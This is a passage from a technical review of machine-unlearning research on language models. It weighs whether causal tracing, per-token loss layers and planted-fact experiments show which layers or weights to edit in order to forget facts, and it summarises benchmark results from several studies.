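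Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts while the model processes the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Their editing method, ROME, builds on this idea. It changes one feed-forward matrix in one layer so that the subject retrieves a new value and the model answers, for example, "Paris" instead of "Seattle". They conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, knowing which layer holds a fact may not help much in choosing where to edit.

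### Tracing results and the best layer to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, could already complete. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at every layer, then used ROME to replace the fact with a false one, separately at nine layers from the first to the last. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at layer 6 should work best on the facts with a strong tracing effect at that layer.

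They expressed the tracing effect as the share of the lost probability that the restoration wins back:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In the Space Needle example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. A restoration that raised it to 0.462 would have an effect of 0.5. The default was to restore the feed-forward outputs of five adjacent layers at once.

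Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 between the tracing effect and edit success at layer 6, and correlations close to zero at most other layers. In their regressions, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

These first figures probably exaggerate the contrast. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. The 94.7% may mostly reflect ROME's failure at layer 28.

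A second experiment suffers less from this weakness and is closer to unlearning. Its goal was to erase a fact, for example by lowering the probability of "Spain" after a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. Hase and colleagues used the 489 facts to which the model gave a probability of at least 2%. The table gives the share of the variation in success that each regression explained.

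| Erasure method | Layer alone | Tracing effect alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 64.3% | 2.8% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning five layers | 69.8% | 2.5% | 70.0% |
| ROME, one layer | 85.7% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| MEMIT, five layers | 92.5% | 1.9% | 92.5% |

MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads the edit over several layers. When fine-tuning changed one layer, more than a third of the variation in edit success remained after accounting for the layer, and tracing explained almost none of it. The result also held in a smaller check on changing facts with ROME. Hase and colleagues then picked out 74 facts that seemed to have a clear location because their tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, but tracing still didn't help predict edit success.

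Their explanation is that a hidden state accumulates information from layer to layer, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. They sum this up as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They leave testing this to later work and note that it would be surprising if true, because transformer layers are not normally interchangeable.

The study measured success by the model's output. An edit to a layer far from the stored fact counted as fully successful if it suppressed "Spain", even if the fact remained in the weights. The results are therefore strong evidence against using tracing to decide where to change an answer, but they don't show whether tracing can help remove the underlying knowledge. Tests with planted knowledge are better suited to that question. The study also covered only short English prompts and two models, the larger of which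 was GPT-J, with six billion parameters.

Researchers still choose layers by tracing. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B because the effects of freezing the feed-forward networks and freezing attention differed most there. They averaged tracing results over many facts, and Hase and colleagues' fact-by-fact results don't rule out choosing layers that way. The choice of layer mattered a great deal in Hase and colleagues' regressions, and an average could still identify a good region by luck or for reasons unrelated to storage.

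### Unlearning with the first six layers of OLMo

Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used tracing in a public unlearning competition. The organizers had fine-tuned two sizes of OLMo, an open language model, on material that included invented stories and personal details, and teams had to remove part of this material from the models. Agrawal and Huang traced 125 questions, such as one about an invented person's Social Security number. Restoring hidden states in the first six layers (0 to 5) brought back the correct answers.

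They then froze the layers above and trained these six with gradient difference, computing the loss at the output. This is bottom selection, with one addition. The weight on the retain loss grows when that loss gets worse. If ΔL is the increase since the start of training, the weight is

$$\alpha = 0.3 \times 6^{\Delta L} + 0.8$$

rounded and kept within fixed limits. An increase of 1 would raise the weight from 1.1 to 2.6, so training responds quickly to damage.

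Agrawal and Huang compared several sets of weights in the 7-billion-parameter model, training each for eight epochs. In the table, "text" measures how closely the model's continuation of a document matches the original, and "facts" is the share of questions it answers exactly right. MMLU accuracy was about 0.51 before unlearning.

| Updated weights | Forget set: text / facts | Retain set: text / facts | MMLU |
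|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.74 / 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Layers 0–5, attention and feed-forward | 0.24 / 0.15 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Layers 0–5, attention only | 0.54 / 0.61 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Layers 0–5, feed-forward only | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.95 / 0.84 | 0.48 |

Bottom selection can remove answers. When both parts of the six layers were trained, the model answered 95% of the retain questions but only 15% of the forget questions. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, bottom selection lowered forget accuracy only slightly. Training all layers made the model forget all the facts it was meant to forget, but also most of those it was meant to retain. A shorter run might have struck a better balance.

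The experiment doesn't show that tracing found the right layers. Agrawal and Huang didn't train any other group of six, such as the last six or the middle six, so any six layers might have worked as well. Meng and colleagues' frozen run also suggests another explanation for Agrawal and Huang's tracing result. Restoring an early hidden state removes much of the noise from the subject before most of the model has run, so it should bring back the answer even if the model looks up the fact in a later layer.

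Agrawal and Huang's competition results also show that utility scores can be misleading. They report that the smaller model, which took second place in its track, kept 88% of its MMLU accuracy. But that accuracy was only about 0.27 before unlearning and 0.24 afterwards, and guessing would score 0.25. The larger model started well above chance, at 0.509, and fell to 0.275. They suspect that their method overfitted the final dataset, which was twice as large as the public one.

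### Tracing feed-forward networks and attention separately

Fang and colleagues trace each layer's feed-forward network and attention separately in their method, KUDA. They want to change the weights that store knowledge and spare those that gather information from the context. For component m in layer l, the score is the average gain in probability over B prompts and T token positions:

$$\mathrm{CE}^{l}_{m} = \frac{1}{B\,T}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}\right)$$

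A sliding window then turns the feed-forward scores into a choice of four adjacent layers:

1. Take the ten layers with the highest scores and put them in order of depth.
2. Start with the sixth of them and form a window from the layer below it, the layer itself and the two layers above.
3. Accept the window if at least three of its four layers are among the ten. Otherwise, move on to the next candidate towards the output.

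In Fang and colleagues' main comparison, the chosen window is layers 6 to 9. On forget examples, training turns the hidden state after layer 9 away from its original direction. Before each update, the method removes the parts of the gradient that would most affect retain examples.

Fang and colleagues kept this procedure and changed the layers. They describe the outcomes as follows:

| Updated layers | Outcome |
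|---|---|
| 3–6, which have the highest feed-forward scores | Little forgotten, severe loss of utility |
| 6–9, KUDA's choice | Effective forgetting, little loss of utility |
| Other choices within 4–9 | Nearly as good |
| 10–12, which also have high scores | Severe loss of utility |
| 12–15 | Little forgotten |
| 21–24 | Little forgotten |

The KUDA experiment is a better test of depth than the one on OLMo because several of its layer groups are the same size, with four layers each. It also adds to the evidence from RMU, which worked poorly in late layers when its target vector was too short. KUDA's forgetting loss has no target length because it depends only on the direction of the hidden state, yet KUDA still failed at layers 21 to 24.

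The comparison is a weak answer to Hase and colleagues, though, because the layers with the highest tracing scores were among the worst choices. KUDA avoids them only because its search starts in the middle of the ranked layers, a rule Fang and colleagues adopted after seeing that results depended on position. The chosen band also overlaps with layers 5 to 7, which RMU already updates in one of the same models without tracing.

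KUDA doesn't locate the particular knowledge to be forgotten either. Tracing takes about two to three hours per model, so Fang and colleagues run it once on 1,000 general facts and reuse the result. They justify this by showing that the scores follow a similar pattern for questions about Harry Potter and about news articles. Scores that are similar across topics may help find a suitable region of the model, but they can't show where one topic is stored.

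The decision not to train attention has stronger support. In another test, Fang and colleagues also trained the matrix in each selected layer that determines what information attention passes on. Each cell below gives percent accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, its cybersecurity questions and MMLU.

| Model | Before unlearning | Feed-forward only | Feed-forward and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
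| Zephyr-7B | 63.8 / 43.8 / 58.1 | 29.9 / 26.8 / 57.1 | 41.4 / 27.9 / 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.6 / 41.8 / 63.3 | 29.2 / 25.0 / 60.6 | 28.3 / 25.0 / 52.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.2 / 45.1 / 73.0 | 28.4 / 26.2 / 68.9 | 27.5 / 25.9 / 45.8 |

Training attention as well as the feed-forward networks lowered MMLU accuracy by 9 to 24 points and caused almost no extra forgetting. The researchers kept the settings they had chosen for feed-forward training, and a lower learning rate might have reduced the drop in accuracy. On OLMo, training both also lowered MMLU accuracy, but it made the model forget much more.

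### Grafting a hidden state into a model that never saw the facts

Causal tracing gives the clean hidden state to the same model that learned the fact, so that model's later layers may supply part of the answer. No choice of scores can fix this. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using two models.

Both models start from Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers fine-tune the target model on all of TOFU's fictitious authors, and the oracle on all but the 5% of authors in the forget set. The oracle is therefore the ideal result of unlearning.

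For each token of an answer about a forgotten author, both models read the question and the correct answer up to that point. The researchers then replace the oracle's hidden state after layer ℓ at the last position with the target model's, and the oracle runs its remaining layers. This vector is the only one that comes from the target model, which knows the facts.

The oracle predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly without a graft and 100% with one. It could reach 61% without information about the authors because many tokens follow from the question or from ordinary grammar, as in "The author's full name is".

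Part of this success is almost guaranteed. If the graft comes after layer 32, the oracle applies only its final normalization and unembedding matrix. These should be nearly the same in both models, because the models share a starting point and differ only by a short round of fine-tuning. The oracle would then give nearly the same answer as the target model, so perfect accuracy at that depth would mainly confirm that the target model has memorized its training data.

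How early the graft begins to work is more informative. Kim and colleagues divide the computation into formation, during which the model builds the answer into the hidden state, and readout, during which the remaining layers turn that hidden state into a token. They place the boundary at the earliest layer from which the graft works at every later layer too:

$$\ell^{*}(x) = \min\left\{\ell : \arg\max \tilde{M}_{k+1:L}\big(h_k(x)\big) = t \;\text{ for all } k \ge \ell\right\}$$

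Here h_k(x) is the target model's hidden state after layer k, the subscripted M̃ is the oracle's layers above k, L is the number of layers, and t is the correct token. If the graft works at layers 4, 6, 7 and 8 of an eight-layer model, the boundary is layer 6, because the graft fails at layer 5 and works at every later layer.

Kim and colleagues measured the boundary for the tokens that the oracle could not predict on its own, and found that it varied widely. The oracle, which had never seen the author, could complete the prediction from a fairly early layer for some tokens but only from a much later layer for others. Kim and colleagues conclude that no single loss layer suits the whole forget set. They also argue that unlearning should leave readout unchanged, because the oracle, as the ideal model, performs it just as well.

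The boundary shows the layer by which the answer has reached the last position, not where the model stores the fact. The graft replaces only the state at that position, and Meng and colleagues' results suggest that the model first retrieves a fact at the subject's tokens and copies it to the end of the prompt later. A graft made before the copying will fail, even if the target model retrieved the fact many layers earlier. If the boundary is at layer 24, for example, the weights that store the fact could be in layer 10.

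### A loss layer for every token

An oracle isn't available in real unlearning tasks, so TULIP estimates the boundary with the logit lens. It picks the earliest layer where the correct token ranks first and stays first in all later layers. Kim and colleagues compared the logit lens with two versions that need extra training and found that it best separated hidden states before the true boundary from those after it. However, they judged this by the size of the correct token's score, not by how many layers the estimate was off.

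At the estimated boundary, the forgetting loss makes the hidden state perpendicular to the direction that stands for the correct token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\cos^2\!\big(\phi(h_{\hat{\ell}}(x)),\, w_t\big)\right]$$

Here φ is the model's final normalization, ℓ̂ is the estimated boundary and w_t is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t. The logit lens computes the token's score from the overlap between the same two vectors, so the score is zero when the loss is zero. A retain term keeps the hidden states of retain examples close to their original values at every layer. This term is needed because the readout layers for one token may be formation layers for another.

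The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU, averaged over three runs. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with the oracle. Utility is the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on questions it should still answer.

| Method | Forget quality, 5% of authors | Utility | Forget quality, 10% of authors | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
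| NPO | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| SimNPO | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| LUNAR | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

By the usual convention, a p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two models. Both 0.54 and 0.89 are above that threshold, so the gap between them matters less than it seems to. TULIP's lead is clearer with 10% of the authors, although in that setting LUNAR did better on Llama 3.2 3B, scoring 0.37 to TULIP's 0.16.

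The wording of the answers also resembled the oracle's. In one example, the correct name of an invented geology author is Hina Ameen. The oracle, which was not trained on data about this author, answered Anaya Jehangir. After TULIP, the target model gave the same wrong name, while the model treated with RMU still answered Hina Ameen.

On WMDP, TULIP lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy from 64.7% to 37.0%, the lowest of the six methods Kim and colleagues tested. RMU lowered it only to 45.2%, although Dang and colleagues had reached 28.8% with RMU on the same model. Two of Kim and colleagues' choices may explain the difference. They searched for RMU's loss layer between layers 20 and 25, with target lengths of 2 to 7, which Dang and colleagues' results suggest are too short at that depth. They also used retain texts close in subject to the forget texts, which makes the task harder for every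 method.

TULIP's forgetting persisted when the researchers rephrased the questions, but rounding the weights to four bits reduced forget quality from 0.89 to 0.30. They did not test the effect of retraining.

### A late loss layer that changes the whole model

To test whether choosing a layer for each token matters, Kim and colleagues applied TULIP's loss at one fixed layer for all tokens, then repeated this with other layers across the model. Forget quality was best near the next-to-last layer, but still lower than TULIP's. Utility hardly changed for most choices of layer.

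It would be easy to read this as support for head selection, but the experiment changed different weights. A loss on layer 31 sends gradients to layers 1 to 31, and Kim and colleagues did not freeze the lower ones. Several experiments in this field have a late loss or a loss at the output, and they differ greatly in what the forgetting loss can change:

| Experiment | Position of the forgetting loss | Layers it can change |
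|---|---|---|
| Head selection of four layers with gradient difference | Output | 29–32 |
| RMU applied to layer 30 | Layer 30 | 28–30 |
| TULIP's loss fixed at layer 31 | Layer 31 | 1–31 |
| Agrawal and Huang's method | Output | The first six |

When lower layers store a fact, head selection can only suppress the answer. With a loss on layer 31 and nothing frozen, training can also weaken the fact in those lower layers. This setup is close to uniform selection, as in Tang and Khanna's experiments with a late loss. Successful forgetting in this setup doesn't prove that the storage layers changed, because the loss measures only the result at layer 31 and Kim and colleagues don't report how much each layer changed.

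The paper explains the pattern by how many tokens the loss covers. A loss applied at a deeper layer can change the formation layers of more tokens, which helps forgetting. But for tokens where the boundary between formation and readout comes early, it also disturbs readout layers, which makes the retain set harder to protect. The best fixed layer was close to the output, so covering more tokens seems to have mattered more than leaving readout layers undisturbed.

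Another possible explanation is the form of the loss. TULIP's loss removes the overlap between a hidden state and the output direction of the correct token. In early layers there may be no such overlap yet, even if the model already has the information in another form. The loss would then start close to zero, and training would change almost nothing. RMU doesn't depend on that overlap, and it worked well between layers 5 and 9 in several models. The best depth for TULIP's loss may therefore depend more on the form of the loss than on where the model stores the knowledge.

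### Moving the boundary and lending it to other methods

Kim and colleagues also tested moving each token's loss layer earlier or later, shifting all tokens by the same number of layers. Forget quality was best when the loss stayed at the estimated boundary. They argue that a loss placed earlier lets the following layers rebuild the answer, and that one placed later interferes with readout.

This result is stronger evidence for choosing a layer for each token than the fixed-layer test is, because the shifted layers vary as much as the original ones and only their match with the tokens changes. A stricter control would randomly assign each token another token's boundary. The result also comes from a single training run.

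TULIP's result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who found that information about single facts didn't help in choosing which layer's weights to edit. TULIP uses the boundary to decide where to compute a loss, and training can then change any layer below that point. The loss and the boundary both rely on the logit lens, so it is not surprising that they work best together.

Kim and colleagues then gave four other methods TULIP's layer for each token and otherwise kept their objectives. These figures are for Llama 3.1 8B and 5% of TOFU's authors, again from one run:

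| Method | Utility: original / with TULIP's layers | Forget quality: original / with TULIP's layers |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.942 / 0.937 | 0.088 / 0.394 |
| NPO | 0.859 / 0.945 | 0.394 / 0.545 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 / 0.940 | 0.003 / 0.112 |
| Gradient difference | 0.797 / 0.944 | 0.0000000036 / 0.00012 |

Utility improves greatly for the three methods that normally compute their loss at the output, reaching the oracle's level of 0.943. The gains in forgetting are less certain. NPO's forget quality rose by 0.15, which could be noise, since the original version had a standard deviation of 0.17 over three runs. Gradient difference improved by a factor of more than 30,000 but still failed the test completely.

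For those three methods, the change also combines two steps, moving the loss from the output to an inner layer and choosing that layer separately for each token. A run with the loss at one fixed inner layer would separate the two, but the comparison doesn't include one. RMU already used an inner layer, so its result is the closest to a test of per-token choice alone. Its forget quality rose from 0.088 to 0.394, an increase far larger than the original version's standard deviation of 0.04 over three runs, and its utility barely fell.

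## Experiments in which the storage location is known in advance

TULIP's boundary shows when an answer reaches the end of the prompt. Like causal tracing and gradient scores, it doesn't identify the weights that store the fact. So when an edit to selected layers fails, the researchers may have picked the wrong layers, or the location of the knowledge may not matter for unlearning.

Researchers can test whether it helps to edit the weights that store a fact by planting new facts in weights they choose, then editing either those weights or others. Lee and colleagues did this and found no benefit from editing the weights that held the facts. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, concluded that precise editing makes forgetting more thorough and harder to undo. Both groups spread the planted facts over almost the whole depth of the model, so neither study can show which of head,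 bottom and uniform selection works best.

### Comparing edits fairly

An edit can usually forget more by damaging more, so a single pair of scores can mislead. Lee and colleagues trace out a curve instead. They run unlearning until the model has forgotten nearly all of the forget set, and then blend the weights of the original model, θ_o, with those of the unlearned model, θ:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_o + \alpha\,\theta$$

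Raising α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives 21 models. Each model is scored on how much of an answer it must be given before it can complete the rest. If it needs the first three of ten words, the answer has a strength of 0.7. Forgetting is 1 minus the average strength on the forget set, and retention is the average strength on the retain set. The area under the curve of retention against forgetting is larger when the models retain more at a given level of forgetting.

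Their other measure is TOFU's forget quality at the blend where utility has dropped to 95% of its original value. The scores are negative and appear to be logarithms of p-values, so values closer to zero are better.

Lee and colleagues first used these measures to compare three existing methods of picking value vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. One method ranks vectors by how strongly they activate, while the other two, MemFlex and WAGLE, use gradients on the forget and retain sets. The researchers then used NPO to update only the 10% of vectors that each method ranked highest. Randomly picked vectors beat all three methods on both measures in both models. In Llama, the area was 0.529 for random vectors and between 0.491 and 0.525 for the three methods. MemFlex was originally designed to select larger modules and WAGLE to select single weights, so adapting them to value vectors may have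 weakened them.

### Facts planted in a tenth of the value vectors

Perhaps those methods simply found the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues chose the location themselves:

1. Train the model on TOFU's retain set, updating all weights. This produces the ideal model.
2. Pick 10% of the value vectors at random from the whole model and train only these on the forget set. Everything the model learns from that set is now in these vectors.
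3. Pick another 10% at random from the remaining vectors.
4. Run unlearning twice from the same starting point, once updating only the planted vectors and once updating only the other set.

They did this with NPO, RMU, weighted gradient ascent and direct preference optimization (DPO). Weighted gradient ascent concentrates on the tokens that the model predicts most confidently. DPO trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" to the original answer. No run included a retain loss. In each cell below, the first number is for the planted vectors and the second is for the other random set, both averaged over five runs.

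| Objective | Llama: area | Llama: forget quality at 95% utility | OLMo: area | OLMo: forget quality at 95% utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 / 0.586 | −10.00 / −10.33 | 0.605 / 0.609 | −13.77 / −13.88 |
| NPO | 0.619 / 0.625 | −8.56 / −9.45 | 0.639 / 0.638 | −14.33 / −14.19 |
| DPO | 0.492 / 0.497 | −13.60 / −13.26 | 0.568 / 0.561 | −13.52 / −13.62 |
| RMU | 0.502 / 0.506 | −13.64 / −13.75 | 0.439 / 0.437 | −13.62 / −12.95 |

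The planted vectors did better than the random ones in nine of the 16 comparisons, about what chance would give, and every p-value was above 0.3. High p-values don't prove that the two are equal, but the area never differed by more than 0.007 between them, whereas switching from NPO to RMU in OLMo lowered it by 0.2.

When the loss is computed on the model's output, training can change the planted vectors in any way that hides the answer, so knowing where the facts are stored might not help. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained Llama to reproduce the ideal model's feed-forward outputs at every layer. Training the random vectors brought Llama about as close to those outputs as training the planted ones.

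A likely reason is that all the value vectors in a layer add to the same hidden state. Suppose a planted vector in layer 12 pushes that state towards an author's birthplace. Training can change another vector in layer 12 that responds to the same question so that it pushes the opposite way. The layer's output is then the same as if the planted vector had changed, but the fact is still in the weights. Lee and colleagues measured only outputs, so their experiment can't distinguish this from removal.

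Two of their choices also weaken parts of the test. They computed RMU's loss at layer 21, so no vector above that layer could change. They also used a target of length 2, which Dang and colleagues' results suggest is too short at that depth. At 95% utility, even the best score in the table corresponds to a p-value below 0.001. None of the models came close to the ideal one, so this measure compares degrees of incomplete forgetting.

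The experiment's main limitation for choosing layers is that Lee and colleagues drew both sets from the whole model. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 value vectors, of which about 1,430 are in the planted set and about as many are in the other. Every edit therefore covered all depths equally, so the experiment doesn't test which layers to change, only which vectors to change within them.

### How LACUNA fixes the location

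Boglioni and colleagues planted facts during continued pretraining, which is closer to how models normally learn. They mixed invented personal data about 1,200 people with 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. When the model trained on text about a person, they set the gradient to zero for all weights outside the share assigned to that person's group. Training on ordinary text still updated every weight. They also tried shares of 1% and 2%, but the models then memorized too little.

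The planted weights are individual numbers scattered through the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer except the last two, which the researchers later used to teach the model to answer questions. Three of the groups form the forget set and three form the retain set, so the facts to forget occupy 15% of the eligible weights, and the facts to keep are stored in different weights.

They did this with OLMo 2 1B, which has 16 layers, and OLMo 3 7B, which has 32, and tested four unlearning methods:

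- SimNPO updates the model without looking for a location.
- MemFlex uses gradients to select the modules it changes.
- AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME and MEMIT, edits feed-forward matrices in layers 4 to 8.
- OracleGrad, which they built for comparison, applies gradient difference but changes only the weights that hold the forget set.

To score precision, Boglioni and colleagues rated every weight by how much unlearning changed it, or by how far it moved back towards its value before planting. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight has a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-planted weight. A method that changes only planted weights would score 1, and one whose changes are unrelated to the location would score 0.5. The researchers tried several ratings and reported the highest score for each method.

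The next table gives results for email addresses and phone numbers. "Recalled" is the percentage of answer tokens in the forget set that the model still predicts correctly. The precision scores and the changes in MMLU accuracy come from the email runs. Each cell gives the 1B model first and the 7B model second.

| Method | Precision | Emails recalled | Phone numbers recalled | Change in MMLU (points) |
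|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 / 0.500 | 63.2 / 37.1 | 39.4 / 29.5 | +0.1 / +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 / 0.500 | 36.8 / 1.6 | 1.5 / 9.9 | −1.5 / −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 / 0.512 | 17.7 / 9.8 | 1.7 / 1.1 | −1.8 / −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 / 0.911 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 6.3 / 11.0 | −1.2 / −1.5 |

OracleGrad's precision is high by design, because it can change only the planted weights. The scores near 0.5 show that the other methods didn't single out the planted weights, but not that AlphaEdit chose the wrong layers. Suppose a method changes every weight in layers 1 to 8 and nothing else. About 15% of the weights hold the forget set, both in those layers and in the other eligible layers, so a planted weight is no more likely to have changed than any other, and the score is 0.5. Any other choice of whole layers would give the same score, so LACUNA's precision score can't show whether one depth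 is better than another.

### Forgetting, utility and recovery in LACUNA

Precise targeting was not necessary for forgetting, as measured by the model's output. Boglioni and colleagues tested two models on emails, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's license numbers. In six of the eight combinations of model and data type, models recalled no more of the forget set after MemFlex than after OracleGrad. OracleGrad beat SimNPO in six combinations but did worse on phone numbers in both models.

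OracleGrad's advantage is clearer in what it preserved. It never lowered MMLU accuracy by more than 1.5 points, while SimNPO lowered it by 25 to 31 points in the 7B model. (The main text describes SimNPO's damage to utility as slight, which is accurate only for the smaller model.) MemFlex kept MMLU accuracy within two points of the original, but the average probability of the correct retain answers fell below 35% in every combination, whereas it stayed above 99% with OracleGrad.

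For the recovery test, the researchers repeated the question-answering training on data about other people, then prompted the model 200 times for each forgotten person's details. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, while MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked many. For the numerical data, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad, despite a precision of about 0.51, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. More precise methods therefore did not always resist recovery better. The attack was also mild compared with Deeb and Roger's retraining test, because the question-answering training changes only the last two layers and uses none of the forgotten facts.

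### Why the conclusions differ

Both studies found that a model can stop giving an answer without any targeted change to the weights that store it, but they reach different conclusions about whether knowing which weights those are helps. Lee and colleagues have the better control for this question because they ran the same objective on the planted weights and on an equally large random set. OracleGrad differs from its competitors in both its objective and the weights it changes, so Boglioni and colleagues would have needed to run gradient difference on another random 15% of the weights to show that the location made the difference.

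LACUNA also gives precise targeting an advantage that it lacked in the earlier study. Lee and colleagues taught the retain set to all the weights before planting the forget set, so editing the planted vectors could damage retain facts as easily as editing other vectors. In LACUNA, OracleGrad can't change the weights reserved for the retain facts, a separation that ordinary training doesn't provide.

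Another weakness affects all the LACUNA results. The forget and retain questions always ask for different kinds of data, such as email addresses to forget and phone numbers to keep, so a model could do well by withholding every email address, regardless of whose it was. Boglioni and colleagues chose this arrangement because some methods performed poorly when both sets asked for the same kind of data.

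*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by running ten selection rules with the same objective and the same number of weights. On data derived from TOFU, random value vectors ranked third of ten with both NPO and SimNPO, ahead of MemFlex and WAGLE. This result supports Lee and colleagues. But on LACUNA's 7B model, random vectors ranked ninth with NPO and last with SimNPO.

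This reversal still doesn't show that finding the storage location helps. LACUNA spreads the planted weights across every eligible value vector, where they make up about 15% of the weights, so no choice among whole vectors can isolate the planted facts. The better rules must have succeeded for another reason. The ranking of the rules also changed with the objective, and one that came first with NPO came eighth with SimNPO.

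The evidence so far suggests that stopping a model from giving an answer doesn't require changing the weights that store it. Changing them may make the forgetting last longer, but no one has shown this with the training objective held constant.

### Weights set aside for removal

Developers can also decide where removable knowledge goes before the model learns it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one such method, selective gradient masking. If a developer may later want to remove what an example teaches, that example updates only a designated set of weights. During training on some other examples, the program sets these weights to zero so that the model learns to work without them. Deleting the weights later should remove the knowledge and little else.

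Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to about six million Wikipedia articles. Every feed-forward network in their 1-billion-parameter model has 500 shared units, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article activates its own random set of 100 units from the pool. Facts found in only one article tend to end up in that article's units because few other articles interfere with them there. Facts that recur across articles end up in the shared units. To forget an article, the developer switches off its units from the pool.

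The results closely matched those of retraining without the article. In a separate model also trained on the Harry Potter books, switching off the books' units again matched retraining, even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on part of the books and tested it on the rest. The same fine-tuning undid NPO's unlearning within ten training steps. However, developers have to define the removable sources before training.

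Knowledge that is already in a model is harder to move. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports an attempt to relocate hazardous knowledge in a trained mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its feed-forward networks, or "experts". With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after the researchers removed the designated experts. The masking keeps new target data out of the original experts but doesn't remove the knowledge already in them. Two further training mechanisms moved more of it, and the rest required a separate cleanup.

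This work supports the view that location matters when training has kept the knowledge separate. It doesn't favor any particular depth, because Ghosal and colleagues put removable units in every layer. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, likewise reserved one attention head and 64 feed-forward units in each of 16 layers for biology. They trained six small models with different amounts of gradient masking, then applied ordinary unlearning methods without using the locations of the reserved weights. For the same amount of forgetting, the most strongly separated models lost about a quarter as much on the retain set with two methods, and about three quarters as much with a third.

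The damage from unlearning may therefore depend less on where the unwanted knowledge is stored than on how much it overlaps with the knowledge the model should keep. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may also have changed other properties of the models.

### Crossing planting depth with editing depth

To settle the depth question, researchers could plant the same facts in three copies of a model, using the bottom layers of one, the middle layers of another and the head layers of the third. They would then run unlearning on each copy four separate times, updating the bottom, middle, head or all layers. Every run would change the same number of weights, spread across the whole model when all layers are updated. The loss would stay at the output, and each of the 12 runs would need its own learning rate, since a poorly chosen rate can make a suitable depth look bad.

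If storage location matters, each localized edit should work best on the copy whose facts lie in the same layers. If only the editing depth matters, the same edit should work best in all three copies. Both patterns could also occur together. For example, head edits might lower forget accuracy in every copy, but accuracy might stay low after retraining only in the copy whose facts are in the head layers. The researchers would therefore have to report accuracy both before and after retraining.

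There seems to be no published study of this kind. Qian and colleagues ran a smaller crossed experiment that compared two types of weights instead of different depths. They planted invented facts in Qwen2.5 7B, either in the model's own weights or in small add-on matrices (LoRA), and then unlearned each of 36 targets through both. A score for locating the facts ranked a true location above a false one 98% of the time. Yet editing the add-on matrices worked better for 35 of the 36 targets, and the true location was the better place to edit for only 17. This is what one would expect if storage location hardly matters. Like Lee and colleagues, though, they measured forgetting minus damage and did not run a retraining test.

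*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) varies which layers are edited, but not which layers the facts are planted in. Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and Qwen3 0.6B (28 layers) the birth cities of invented people by training all the weights. Kaleem then applied NPO with a retain term, updating only the last layer or roughly the last quarter of the layers. The frozen layers below produced exactly the same hidden states as before, so any information about the cities in those states remained.

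This head selection worked very well when judged by the models' answers. It lowered forget accuracy from 100% to 15% or less, and GPT-2 still answered at least 98% of the retain questions. Updating all layers with NPO damaged the models' general text prediction more for the same amount of forgetting. So head selection is less likely to have failed in Guo and colleagues' comparison simply because of its position.

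Other measurements showed that the facts had survived. Kaleem trained simple classifiers to identify the correct city from the hidden states, and they were much more accurate than in a model that had never learned the facts. After NPO on all layers, the classifiers did little or no better than in the untaught model. Retraining still restored the facts faster than the untaught model could learn them, though the speed advantage was smaller than after head selection.

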